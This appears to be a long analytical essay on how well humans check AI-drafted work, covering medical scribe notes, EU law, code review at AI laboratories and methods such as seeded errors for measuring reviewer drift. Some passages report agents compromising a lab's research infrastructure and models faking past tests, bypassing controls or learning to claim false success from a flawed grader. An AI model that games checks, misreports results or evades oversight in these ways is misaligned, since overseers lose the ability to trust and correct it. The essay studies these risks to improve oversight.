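Doctors seem reluctant to use AI-drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low uptake in real pilots, and nearly all the drafts needed edits before sending. *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations found that drafts can add to the editing work. A doctor who discards a generic draft and writes her own reply is maintaining her standards. The pilots don't show how many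 errors remained in the drafts that doctors did send.

The best evidence that human review catches errors in notes comes from speech recognition. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often makes no sense in context, so it is easier to catch than a plausible but wrong sentence in an AI scribe's summary.

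Suppose that 31 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error, as Fox and colleagues found. If doctors miss two thirds of these drafts, as in the message experiment, about 21 of the 100 signed notes still contain a serious error. If review works as well as it did for speech recognition, about four do. Neither study tested doctors on notes from an ambient scribe, so the true number could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

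### What doctors change

Comparisons of AI drafts with the final notes show that many clinicians change more than the wording. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They identified 713 edits, each of which could fall into several categories. Tests, procedures or orders accounted for 40% of edits, symptoms for 30%, medication for 27% and diagnoses for 26%. Only 7% concerned tone or how certain the note sounded. One clinician, for example, corrected the dose in "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg".

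These clinicians clearly read at least part of what they signed. But the sample included only notes that someone had edited, and the researchers didn't compare the final notes with recordings of the visits. The study therefore can't show how often clinicians missed errors.

The same team then interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Some had found another person's history in a patient's note, including a spouse's transplant. Others said the AI turned a suspicion into a firm diagnosis. One complained that when a doctor says "possibly this", the draft makes it definite.

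Of the 30 interviewees, 26 edited drafts to make them more professional or concise, 25 to satisfy billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and only 17 for accuracy. A doctor can spend several minutes adding the details an insurer wants without looking for false statements in the draft. The interviewees were mostly heavy users who had volunteered, and may take more care than their colleagues.

### Does checking decline with use?

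Clinicians at Capio, a healthcare provider in Sweden, did not spend less time editing AI-drafted notes or leave more of them untouched as they kept using the scribe. Both changes would be expected if they had gradually relaxed. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, 2026) analyzed data on 376,596 notes that clinicians generated between April 2024 and October 2025. They edited about 63% of the notes within the scribe, with a median editing time of 93 seconds. The table compares clinicians' first two months with their later use.

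| | First two months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median editing time, edited notes only | 84.0 seconds | 84.5 seconds |
| Median editing time, with unedited notes as zero | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Notes without any edits | 42.4% | 41.2% |

Both medians for edited notes are below the overall figure of 93 seconds, so the comparison can't have simply split the same notes into two groups. It presumably gave occasional users more weight than the overall figure did.

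The result contrasts with the study of code reviewers by Yu and colleagues, in which approvals rose as people reviewed more AI code. It is the best evidence against drift in medicine so far, but editing time is a poor measure of scrutiny. The clock started at a clinician's first change and stopped at the last one, so doctors could have halved the time they spent reading without changing the table. A doctor who read a draft for three minutes and then corrected one word would have recorded almost no time, while one who took a phone call between two changes might have recorded 20 minutes.

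Counts of edits have similar problems. Doctors may have signed the 138,196 notes with no recorded edits as they were, corrected them later in the hospital's record system or thrown them away. The vendor's system tracks which notes doctors transferred to the record, but the researchers didn't have that information for individual notes.

Stable editing could also hide a change in how carefully doctors check drafts, in either direction. If the drafts improved over those 18 months, doctors who still made as many corrections had become pickier. If doctors settled into a quick routine during their roughly five hours of training, any decline in checking came too early for the study to detect. The Swedish scribe also makes users wait for a review period before they can transfer a note, and managers can see how often their staff edit, so doctors using a product that does less to encourage review may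 behave differently. Some of the study's authors work for the company that sells the scribe, although the statistician doesn't.

Editing took 55% less time for telephone visits than for in-person visits. Telephone notes may simply be shorter and need fewer changes. But Fox and colleagues found the invented examinations in notes from telephone visits, and a doctor who read that part of the note could spot them at once.

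There is little other data over time. O'Kane and colleagues cite studies in which doctors typed a smaller share of the text after adopting a scribe, but a scribe is meant to reduce typing, and typing less doesn't mean reading less. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* reports on a 15-month British pilot in 55 practices, where the scribe got things wrong about one time in ten. The article asks whether an error still counts if the doctor corrects it. It counts against the scribe's accuracy, but only uncorrected errors show what doctors accept as good enough. A single figure for the whole pilot can't show whether doctors corrected fewer errors by the end. To find out, researchers would have to count the errors in the same doctors' signed notes in their first month and again a year later, which none of these studies did.

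### When the patient finds the error

Some errors come to light only because patients read their own records. For *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients in England, collected 44 stories from the public and commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults. Several people had noticed an error that their doctor had missed. One, a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo.

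Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes more of the cases. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient learned of a condition that the test hadn't found. In another summary, a doctor told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

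These cases don't show how often clinicians miss errors, because people with a bad experience are more likely to send in a story. One patient wrote that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes cause more or fewer errors than clinicians do.

Patients also can't be relied on to catch the errors that clinicians miss. They may know that they never took Prozac, but not which test their doctor meant to order. Of the 2,795 people in the poll with an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of any scribe. In many cases there probably wasn't one, but patients who didn't know that a scribe was used had no particular reason to look for its mistakes.

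In the poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with AI scribes if health professionals clearly committed to checking the output, which the rules in England already require.

### Who answers for a signed note?

Clinicians who use an AI scribe are responsible for the notes it drafts. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires users to check notes and letters before adding them to a patient's record, and makes them responsible for keeping the record correct. American physicians are also responsible for what their notes say, according to Medical Economics.

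This establishes who has to check, but not who pays if a patient is harmed. The doctor, her employer and the company that sold the scribe could each have to pay part of the cost. Healthwatch England wants clearer rules on how they share liability for mistakes, which suggests that the current rules leave room for dispute.

The doctor's signature also affects how regulators treat the product. In Britain, a scribe that summarizes a visit for a clinician to review is not a medical device, and Fox and colleagues note that this classification depends on the review. The Swedish scribe is a medical device under European law. Australia's regulator exempts scribes that only transcribe, but not those that suggest a diagnosis the clinician didn't state.

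Legal risk influences what doctors edit. The interviewees at Irvine described changing a firm statement to "low suspicion for lupus", partly to protect themselves in case it turned out to be lupus. Such edits often make a note more truthful too. But a doctor who mainly worries about being sued may check the diagnosis carefully and skim the medication list, where Fox and colleagues found many of the worst errors.

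### What health systems measure

Research on AI scribes mostly measures time and how doctors feel. The randomized trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or work as usual. Over two months, Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. Both scribe groups used the tool in only about a third of visits. Burnout and workload scores improved somewhat with either scribe, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

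A larger observational study of 8,581 clinicians found that those using AI scribes spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour shift, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026). They also saw about half a patient more per week, but their after-hours work on records did not drop significantly.

The trial recorded one mild adverse event, and physicians surveyed said they "occasionally" came across clinically significant inaccuracies. But physicians can report only the inaccuracies they notice. If they stopped reading the drafts, they would report fewer inaccuracies and save more time, so the scribe would look better.

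Some providers check the notes directly. At Capio, the scribe's notes are audited monthly for invented and missing content. Fox and colleagues report that NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and to keep auditing their own documentation. The supplier's rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured, because a stricter checker can raise the share of notes found to contain an error from 28% to 97%.

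None of these studies tracked how many errors remained in signed notes, how often patients asked for corrections, or whether a wrong note led to the wrong treatment. Taylor Anderson, who led an earlier test of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no research had assessed "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart". Guo and colleagues have since examined edited notes, but only to see what clinicians had changed.

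Privacy rules make the missing research harder to do. O'Kane and colleagues recommend deleting recordings and transcripts automatically where appropriate, and the scribe at Capio never stores the audio. This protects patients who have talked about their sex lives or a violent partner, but it also means nobody can play back the visit if a patient and a doctor later disagree about what the note should have said.

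## What is human oversight worth once approval is routine?

A clinical note needs a doctor's signature, a legal brief needs a lawyer's, and most software changes need someone's approval. People who rely on the work take the approval to mean that the approver could have rejected it, understood it well enough to decide whether to reject it, and will answer for it. The signature can look the same even when one of these is no longer true.

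The local lawyer in the Kansas case received the briefs on the day they were due, so he could hardly have held them back, and he didn't know whether the cited cases existed. He still had to answer for the briefs because he had signed them. But if five people approve a report that turns out to be wrong, responsibility can disappear, because each can say that she relied on the other four.

A person who is responsible for work she couldn't stop or understand protects only whoever needs someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

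An approval that catches nothing can be worse than no approval. Suppose 10 of 100 hypothetical reports contain a serious error. A careful approver catches eight, so two do damage. Without an approver, clients know nobody has checked the reports, and they find five of the errors themselves. If an approver signs everything, clients trust the signature and don't check, so all ten errors do damage. The K&L Gates lawyers seem to have acted like these trusting clients when they built on another firm's unchecked outline.

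Attentive and inattentive approvers are hard to tell apart by watching them work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that someone supervising an AI agent may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgment.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

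The Act therefore covers an overseer's power to stop the work and, up to a point, their understanding. But Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't clearly specify how much an overseer has to understand. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) adds that the Act requires the capacity for oversight, not proof that anyone understands. An employer might comply by providing a clear display, a stop button and a trained recruiter, even if the recruiter never disagrees with the system.

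The same paper describes a stricter rule at LLVM, an open-source project that makes software development tools. Contributors there must read AI-generated code before asking others to review it, and must answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI. Comparing this rule with Article 14 is a little unfair, since LLVM's rule applies to the author of a change and Article 14 mainly to the maker of a system. Still, the questions give LLVM's reviewers a way to discover that a contributor didn't understand the code.

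Even a good explanation can mislead, because a clinician who has deferred to an AI may explain its conclusion fluently without having assessed the case independently. Ankolekar (2026) cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions pulled radiologists toward a wrong diagnosis, regardless of their experience.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them from August 2, 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include screening job applicants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, such as toys. Even then, Article 14 generally won't cover using AI to draft a market report or a brief, or an AI laboratory's use of one model to write code for the next.

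### Who reads the code at AI laboratories?

Companies that build the most capable models now use them to write most of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers still spent the same time on review, each line would get about an eighth as much review time.

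Bodkin and colleagues cite similar shares for OpenAI (80%) and Google (75% of new code). Google's figure is for code that AI generated and engineers approved, but it doesn't show what the engineers did before approving it.

Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. This is partly a good sign, because work wouldn't pile up if people approved everything without checking it. But the backlog also creates pressure to review less, and Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it can be merged.

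InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the program. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Even before AI, large programs were often too big for one person to know, but usually somebody had written each part and could explain it, so the greater worry is a part that nobody can explain.

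Some staff describe this. An Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says there is no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another has produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Three people can't show how common this is, but they work where the automation has gone furthest.

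The companies publish a lot about how much work their agents do and very little about how well people understand that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent labor for every human workday. Agents succeeded at many tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but more than half of those successes needed at least one human intervention, so people were still steering much of the work. But a researcher may step in because she has read the code and found a flaw, or only because she saw the program fail. OpenAI gives no figure for how much of the code anyone read.

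One of Anthropic's measures of Claude's performance could improve if people checked its work less. A second copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. An engineer who stops looking for mistakes makes fewer corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Claude also improved on outside tests during this period, so less checking is unlikely to explain most of the rise, but the measure can't distinguish better work from less checking.

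Overseers seem better able to stop AI work than to understand it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release. This was real oversight, though it came after the agents had acted.

Outsiders can't easily judge any of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The reason is understandable, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's approval much as a client relies on a signature.

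### How a flaw could reach the next model

Fixing the code usually gets rid of a bug in an ordinary program, but a flaw in the code that trains an AI model can still affect the model after the code is fixed, because the model has already learned from it.

Suppose a model writes the code that grades another model's answers during training. By mistake, the grader gives full marks to any answer that claims all tests passed, even if they didn't. A busy researcher approves the code after glancing at the results, which look excellent. The model being trained learns to report success falsely. Fixing the grader won't fix that model, which has to be retrained. By the time someone finds the mistake, the model may be writing and reviewing the training code for its successor.

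Bodkin and colleagues warn that such flaws are costly to remove and may be impossible to detect in the finished model. A flaw could also be deliberate. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which models faked their way past failing tests, bypassed controls or earned a high score without doing the task. A researcher who doesn't read the output is less likely to notice such behavior. AI safety researchers have long expected AI to produce work too difficult for people to judge, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight well before then.

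Anthropic describes a similar danger if models come to build their successors without people. The rare misalignment in today's models (behavior that conflicts with their developers' intentions) could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood". Anthropic also says well-aligned models might find safety solutions that people haven't.

These are arguments about what could happen. Besides reading the code, laboratories test finished models, and those tests might well catch a model that lies about its test results. But people also use AI to write and run many of those tests.

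### A minimum of understanding

People who can't read everything an AI produces may still be able to understand enough to oversee it. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cognitive integrity threshold, the least a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI that does it. A person below this threshold can still click "approve" but can't govern the work.

An overseer above the threshold can find faults in output that reads well, reconstruct the reasoning behind it when something goes wrong, and recognize when the work should stop or go to someone else. Lin and colleagues insist that strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another. They don't expect overseers to be able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer needn't remember a language's syntax, but she should know the program's assumptions and how it could fail.

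Organizations would periodically test people's understanding without AI assistance. A programmer might have to diagnose a planted bug, and a doctor might review a chart with errors inserted. If people fail, the organization should help them regain their understanding. If the job itself makes understanding impossible, the organization should redesign the work, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone who can fulfill it. Lin and colleagues argue that in such jobs, blame should fall on those who set them up that way.

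This would protect people in a moral crumple zone, but the threshold is still a hypothesis. Lin and colleagues claim that oversight tends to collapse at a certain point instead of declining steadily, and they report no experiment that found such a point. They explain that in routine cases the AI makes up for what the overseer has forgotten, so nobody notices the loss until an unusual case arrives. Oversight would then seem to collapse suddenly even if the overseer's understanding had faded at a constant rate.

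A pass mark can be useful even if performance doesn't drop sharply just below it, as in a driving test. Lin and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to set the mark for each job. Supervisors also need to be retested, because supervising may itself wear down the skills it requires. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi sum this up as "Oversight degrades the overseer." People matter most in rare emergencies, and routine supervision does the least to prepare them for those.

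Some programmers already apply a version of the idea to each change. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which collects practitioners' advice, describes comprehension gates, which require developers to show they understand AI-written code before merging it. One recommendation is that at least one person should fully understand every change before it goes into use.

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues that reviewing everything at the traditional speed uses up all the time that AI saved. The obvious compromise is to ask for more understanding where more is at stake. A developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that nobody may need to understand the individual lines of a short-lived prototype, but that moving a database requires precise knowledge of every statement. This is sensible as long as somebody checks that the prototype really is short-lived.

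### An oral exam for researchers

Lin and colleagues also warn that checks on understanding can become a formality. If a company rewards speed, people will type whatever gets them past the prompt. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 are meant to prevent this by having an independent expert ask the questions.

The auditors would work inside an AI laboratory for months and follow its research. They would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study it before telling the people responsible. They would then call those people at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, run like a thesis defense. Those being questioned could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers.

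| Area | What somebody on the team must be able to explain | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Design | How the parts fit together and why the team chose them | Thorough |
| Software | What the code does, including unusual cases and failures | Thorough |
| Process | How the team worked and why it changed course | Thorough |
| Findings | What the experiments showed and how the team got there | Familiar |
| Analysis | Which evaluations the team ran and what it did about anomalies | Familiar |

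For each important question, at least one contributor must have an adequate answer, but no single person has to know everything. Contributors don't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already understands. The auditors try to establish what the team knew when it approved the work, so contributors must disclose anything they learned afterwards.

A team can pass, pass on the condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. It fails if it has even one critical gap. The contributors then have to stop developing the contribution, and the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the contributors can show that they understand it. The pause stays in force during an appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. Failures are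 not supposed to count against individuals in their performance reviews, since people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5% would. This assumes that the auditors recognize every failure they examine. If they recognized only half, 17 audits at the 25% failure rate would give about a 90% chance, and a 99% chance would take 35 audits.

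Nobody has tried these audits at a frontier laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and seven hours per audit, excluding onboarding and access setup. The money is trivial for a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on some researchers' AI use. Finding independent people who know enough to question the researchers will be harder. The estimate also leaves out the largest expense, a delayed release after a failed audit, which the pilot would avoid because its results wouldn't be binding.

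The pilot also couldn't show whether the audits work. As Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, if every team passed, the researchers might understand their work well or the auditors might be easy to satisfy. Including a few contributions that the participants were known not to have read would help distinguish between these two explanations.

Even a reliable audit tests whether a team understands its code, not whether the code is correct. A team can explain its grading code well and still have missed the line that rewards false claims. The audit does make it more likely that somebody looked at the code, while a silent approval gives no such assurance. LLVM's rule offers some of the same benefit with far less effort, since a reviewer can ask the author one pointed question about any change. But unlike the embedded auditor, who has no queue to clear, a reviewer with a long queue may not ask.

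### Can machines do the checking?

Perhaps people don't need to understand the code, because machines can check it better. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) withdraws his advice from two years earlier to review every line that AI generates. He now thinks careful human reading isn't the only way to review a change, or always the best one. AI can do much of the reviewing, though every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it.

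Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer would have added to human review.

This doesn't mean the AI reviewer could replace human review. The analysis started from bugs that people had let through, so we can't tell from it how many of the bugs people did catch the AI would have missed. The AI would also have missed two thirds of the bugs that people let through. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the faulty code, and an AI reviewer may be better at finding human mistakes than its own.

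Extra reviewers add less than they seem to when they miss the same errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and each of two AI reviewers catches 70% of them. Nine errors get through if the reviewers miss errors independently, but 30 get through if they are copies of one model and miss the same ones. Even fifty more rounds of review might not catch those 30. Using models from different companies should help, but they may have learned from much of the same text and code. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) finds that agents can struggle to understand code at all, and adding more copies would not fix a weakness they all have.

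A group of AI reviewers might also check less carefully than a single reviewer. People in groups tend to leave a problem for someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. AI agents could do something similar if each treats the others' approval as a sign that the work is sound.

Making one AI responsible for handling whatever the group finds might help, just as putting one person in charge might help the five people who each relied on the other four. But an AI can't be fined, suspended or asked to repay a fee, so a person still has to answer for the result.

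Mathematical proof avoids many of these problems. A simple program checks every step of a formal proof about software, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Such proofs used to be too laborious for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If AI can write the proofs, they could become practical for much more software.

For the properties they cover, these proofs are a much higher standard than human review, because they hold for every case within their terms and not just the ones a reviewer thinks to try. They can also save the reviewer a lot of reading, since the statement of what was proved may be far shorter than the program.

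She does have to read that statement closely. A proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error as long as the input is no larger than a set size, but not that the program gives correct answers or is safe with larger inputs. Somebody has to decide whether those limits matter and which other properties are worth proving. An AI can suggest some, but if it misunderstood what the software was for, it may produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

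The grading code could be proven memory-safe and never crash, and it would still give full marks for false claims every time.

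## How can drift be measured?

Most teams already have data on their reviews, but these figures tend to change in the same direction whether the AI's drafts improve or reviewers stop reading them. To tell which is happening, a team has to keep something constant, such as the drafts people judge or the errors they look for.

### Why the usual figures mislead

The table shows how five common figures respond. Edit distance is how much a reviewer changed between the draft and the final version.

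| Figure | Drafts get better | Reviewers check less | Reviewers learn that managers count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Rises | Rises | Moves towards the target |
| Comments per review | Fall | Fall | Rise, with more quibbles |
| Review time | Falls | Falls | Rises, with drafts left open on screen |
| Edit distance | Falls | Falls | Rises, with more rewording |
| Reverts | Fall | Rise, unless nobody notices the faults | Fall, as people patch code instead |

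Better drafts and less checking have the same effect on the first four figures, so these figures can't be used to tell the two apart. They become even less reliable when reviewers know they are being counted, because a reviewer can add three remarks about commas without following the argument.

Bodkin and colleagues warn that stable figures don't show that people understand the work, and that a change doesn't prove a lack of understanding. They would use such figures to decide where to look more closely. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest a second inspection of code after a long run of approvals by one reviewer. This is sensible, but the run itself proves little. If 2% of drafts are faulty, a perfect reviewer still approves 50 in a row about 36% of the time.

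Asking reviewers how carefully they checked doesn't solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. Participants who missed defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks and others misread evidence of the defect, but both would have looked like scrutiny in an activity log.

### Judging the same work again

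An anchor item is a fixed piece of work that people judge again at intervals. A team could use anchor items as follows:

1. Choose about 60 old drafts, many of them close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.
2. Remove dates, authors' names and anything that reveals whether AI wrote them.
3. Assign them to reviewers at random and record who would accept what.
4. Repeat this six months later, with the same drafts mixed in among new ones.
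5. Count the drafts whose verdict changed.

Suppose reviewers now accept 15 drafts that they had rejected the first time, and reject four that they had accepted. If their standard had stayed the same, the two kinds of change should roughly balance, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

The baseline has to come from the first round of the exercise rather than from the decision somebody made when the draft was new. That decision may have been rushed, and some drafts that were judged too harshly by chance the first time will do better on any second reading.

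Anchor items can also become less useful over time. A market report can go out of date, and reviewers may remember a striking draft, so the team needs a reserve set to replace some of the anchor items.

Another weakness is that reviewers know they are taking part in an exercise. *Blind testing in firearms*, a paper about a crime laboratory, cites research in which analysts behaved differently during declared tests than in routine casework. Anchor items are good for detecting whether reviewers have become more tolerant, but reviewers could judge those items as strictly as ever and still skim real work when they are busy.

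### What airports learned from fake threats

Airports have tested security screeners during routine work for decades, using a system called threat image projection. It adds a prerecorded picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. If the screener flags a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was a fake. A message also appears if the screener misses a fake, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe.

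In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed nearly 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first checked whether each screener's score was consistent by comparing the score on one half of the fakes with the score on the other half. It took about 100 fakes per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. That is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals.

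Reliability grows with the number of fakes in a predictable way. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, a test at the airport with only eight fakes would have had a reliability of about 0.16, so a reviewer's results on eight seeded errors are too unreliable to justify discipline.

The researchers also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. Scores on the fakes therefore help predict how well screeners detect real items, but the fakes were easier to find, so a screener who catches 90% of fakes probably catches less than 90% of real threats.

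Scores rose slowly over the four years, to around 90%. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images. An average screener who stayed all four years would have seen about 2,760 fakes, drawn from two libraries of roughly 1,000 images each, and the airport replaced as little as a tenth of the images a year. If familiarity raised the scores, it could have hidden a decline in screeners' ability to find new threats.

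The airport's system also didn't record proper false alarms, so Buser and colleagues couldn't tell better detection from greater suspicion. A team that tests its reviewers can avoid this problem by including drafts it knows are sound. Similarly, 89 of the 317 samples that the Houston crime laboratory used to test its blood alcohol analysis contained no alcohol, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*.

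### Seeding errors in drafts

Seeded errors are the office equivalent of fake threats. To test reviewers with them, a team can take these steps:

1. Collect errors from past work, including ones that reviewers missed.
2. Put one error into each of a set of sound drafts, and have a second expert confirm that a reviewer could find it.
3. Add drafts that experts have checked and left unchanged.
4. Send all of them through the normal queue, at about the rate at which real errors occur.
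5. Record a catch only when the reviewer identifies the seeded error.
6. Withdraw each draft before anyone relies on it, and tell the reviewer the result.

The fifth step ensures that a reviewer gets no credit for rejecting a faulty draft for an unrelated reason, such as its font. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 people reviewed an AI-written plan and data notebook with eight seeded defects. The grader could count a defect as caught only by citing words the participant wrote. Participants could detect three of the defects only by checking a claim against its evidence. A test without such defects would give too much credit to someone who reads attentively but never opens a source.

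The share of drafts seeded with errors matters because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If a team puts errors in 30% of drafts and real errors occur in 3%, the test may make reviewers more alert than usual. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a similar effect in an AI reviewer that could look up lines in company accounts. When 30% of drafts contained errors but the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the model made about seven fewer lookups. This result comes from one model following its prompt and is not direct evidence about people.

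If software filters the work before people review it, the team should also record whether the software or a person caught each error. Otherwise the combined catch rate could stay high even if people had stopped catching anything. People may also see very little of what the software flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them.

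### More tolerance or weaker detection?

If reviewers catch fewer seeded errors than before, they may be noticing fewer or letting more of them go. The sound drafts help to tell which, because they supply the false alarms that signal detection theory needs. With H as the share of faulty items flagged, F as the share of sound items flagged and z as the inverse of the normal distribution, sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are

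d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Later, if reviewers tolerate more | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Later, if reviewers discriminate worse | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 |

The catch rate falls from 80% to 60% in both cases. In the first, reviewers also flag far fewer sound drafts, so they still tell good drafts from bad about as well as before but object less readily. In the second, they flag as many sound drafts as before but find fewer errors.

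Reviewers who tolerate too much may need examples of work that meets the written standard, or less pressure to approve. Reviewers who have become worse at telling flawed drafts from sound ones need more time, better access to sources or more knowledge of the subject. Telling this second group to be stricter would restore the 80% catch rate only if they also flagged about 40% of sound drafts, twice as many as before.

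*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that factory quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes. Remedies aimed at the criterion would have failed if the inspectors had been losing sensitivity instead.

Stanislaw and Todorov also describe a fix for small samples, where a reviewer may catch every error and z(1) is infinite. The team adds 0.5 to the number of flagged items and 1 to the total, for both faulty and sound items. Ten catches out of ten then count as 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

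A steady d′ is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula assumes that reviewers' impressions of faulty items vary as much as their impressions of sound ones, but faulty items may vary more because some faults are obvious and others subtle. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 airport screeners to flag bags more readily. Their d′ fell, although the instruction should have changed only their criterion. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating

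d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

with s set to 0.5 for X-ray inspection. In the table's second row, d_a falls from 1.60 to 1.21 even though d′ hardly moves. If reviewing drafts works like inspecting X-rays, reviewers who had only become more tolerant would flag about 2% of sound drafts, not 8%. The right value of s may be different for reports or code. A team can estimate it by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict instead of only whether they accept the draft.

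### How many seeded errors are enough?

To detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, a team needs about 80 seeded errors in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.60)² ≈ 78

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the team would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. Detecting smaller changes requires far more errors, about 290 per period for a fall from 80% to 70%.

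The team also needs sound drafts to find out why the catch rate fell. By the same formula, it needs about 130 of them per period to detect a fall in F from 20% to 8%.

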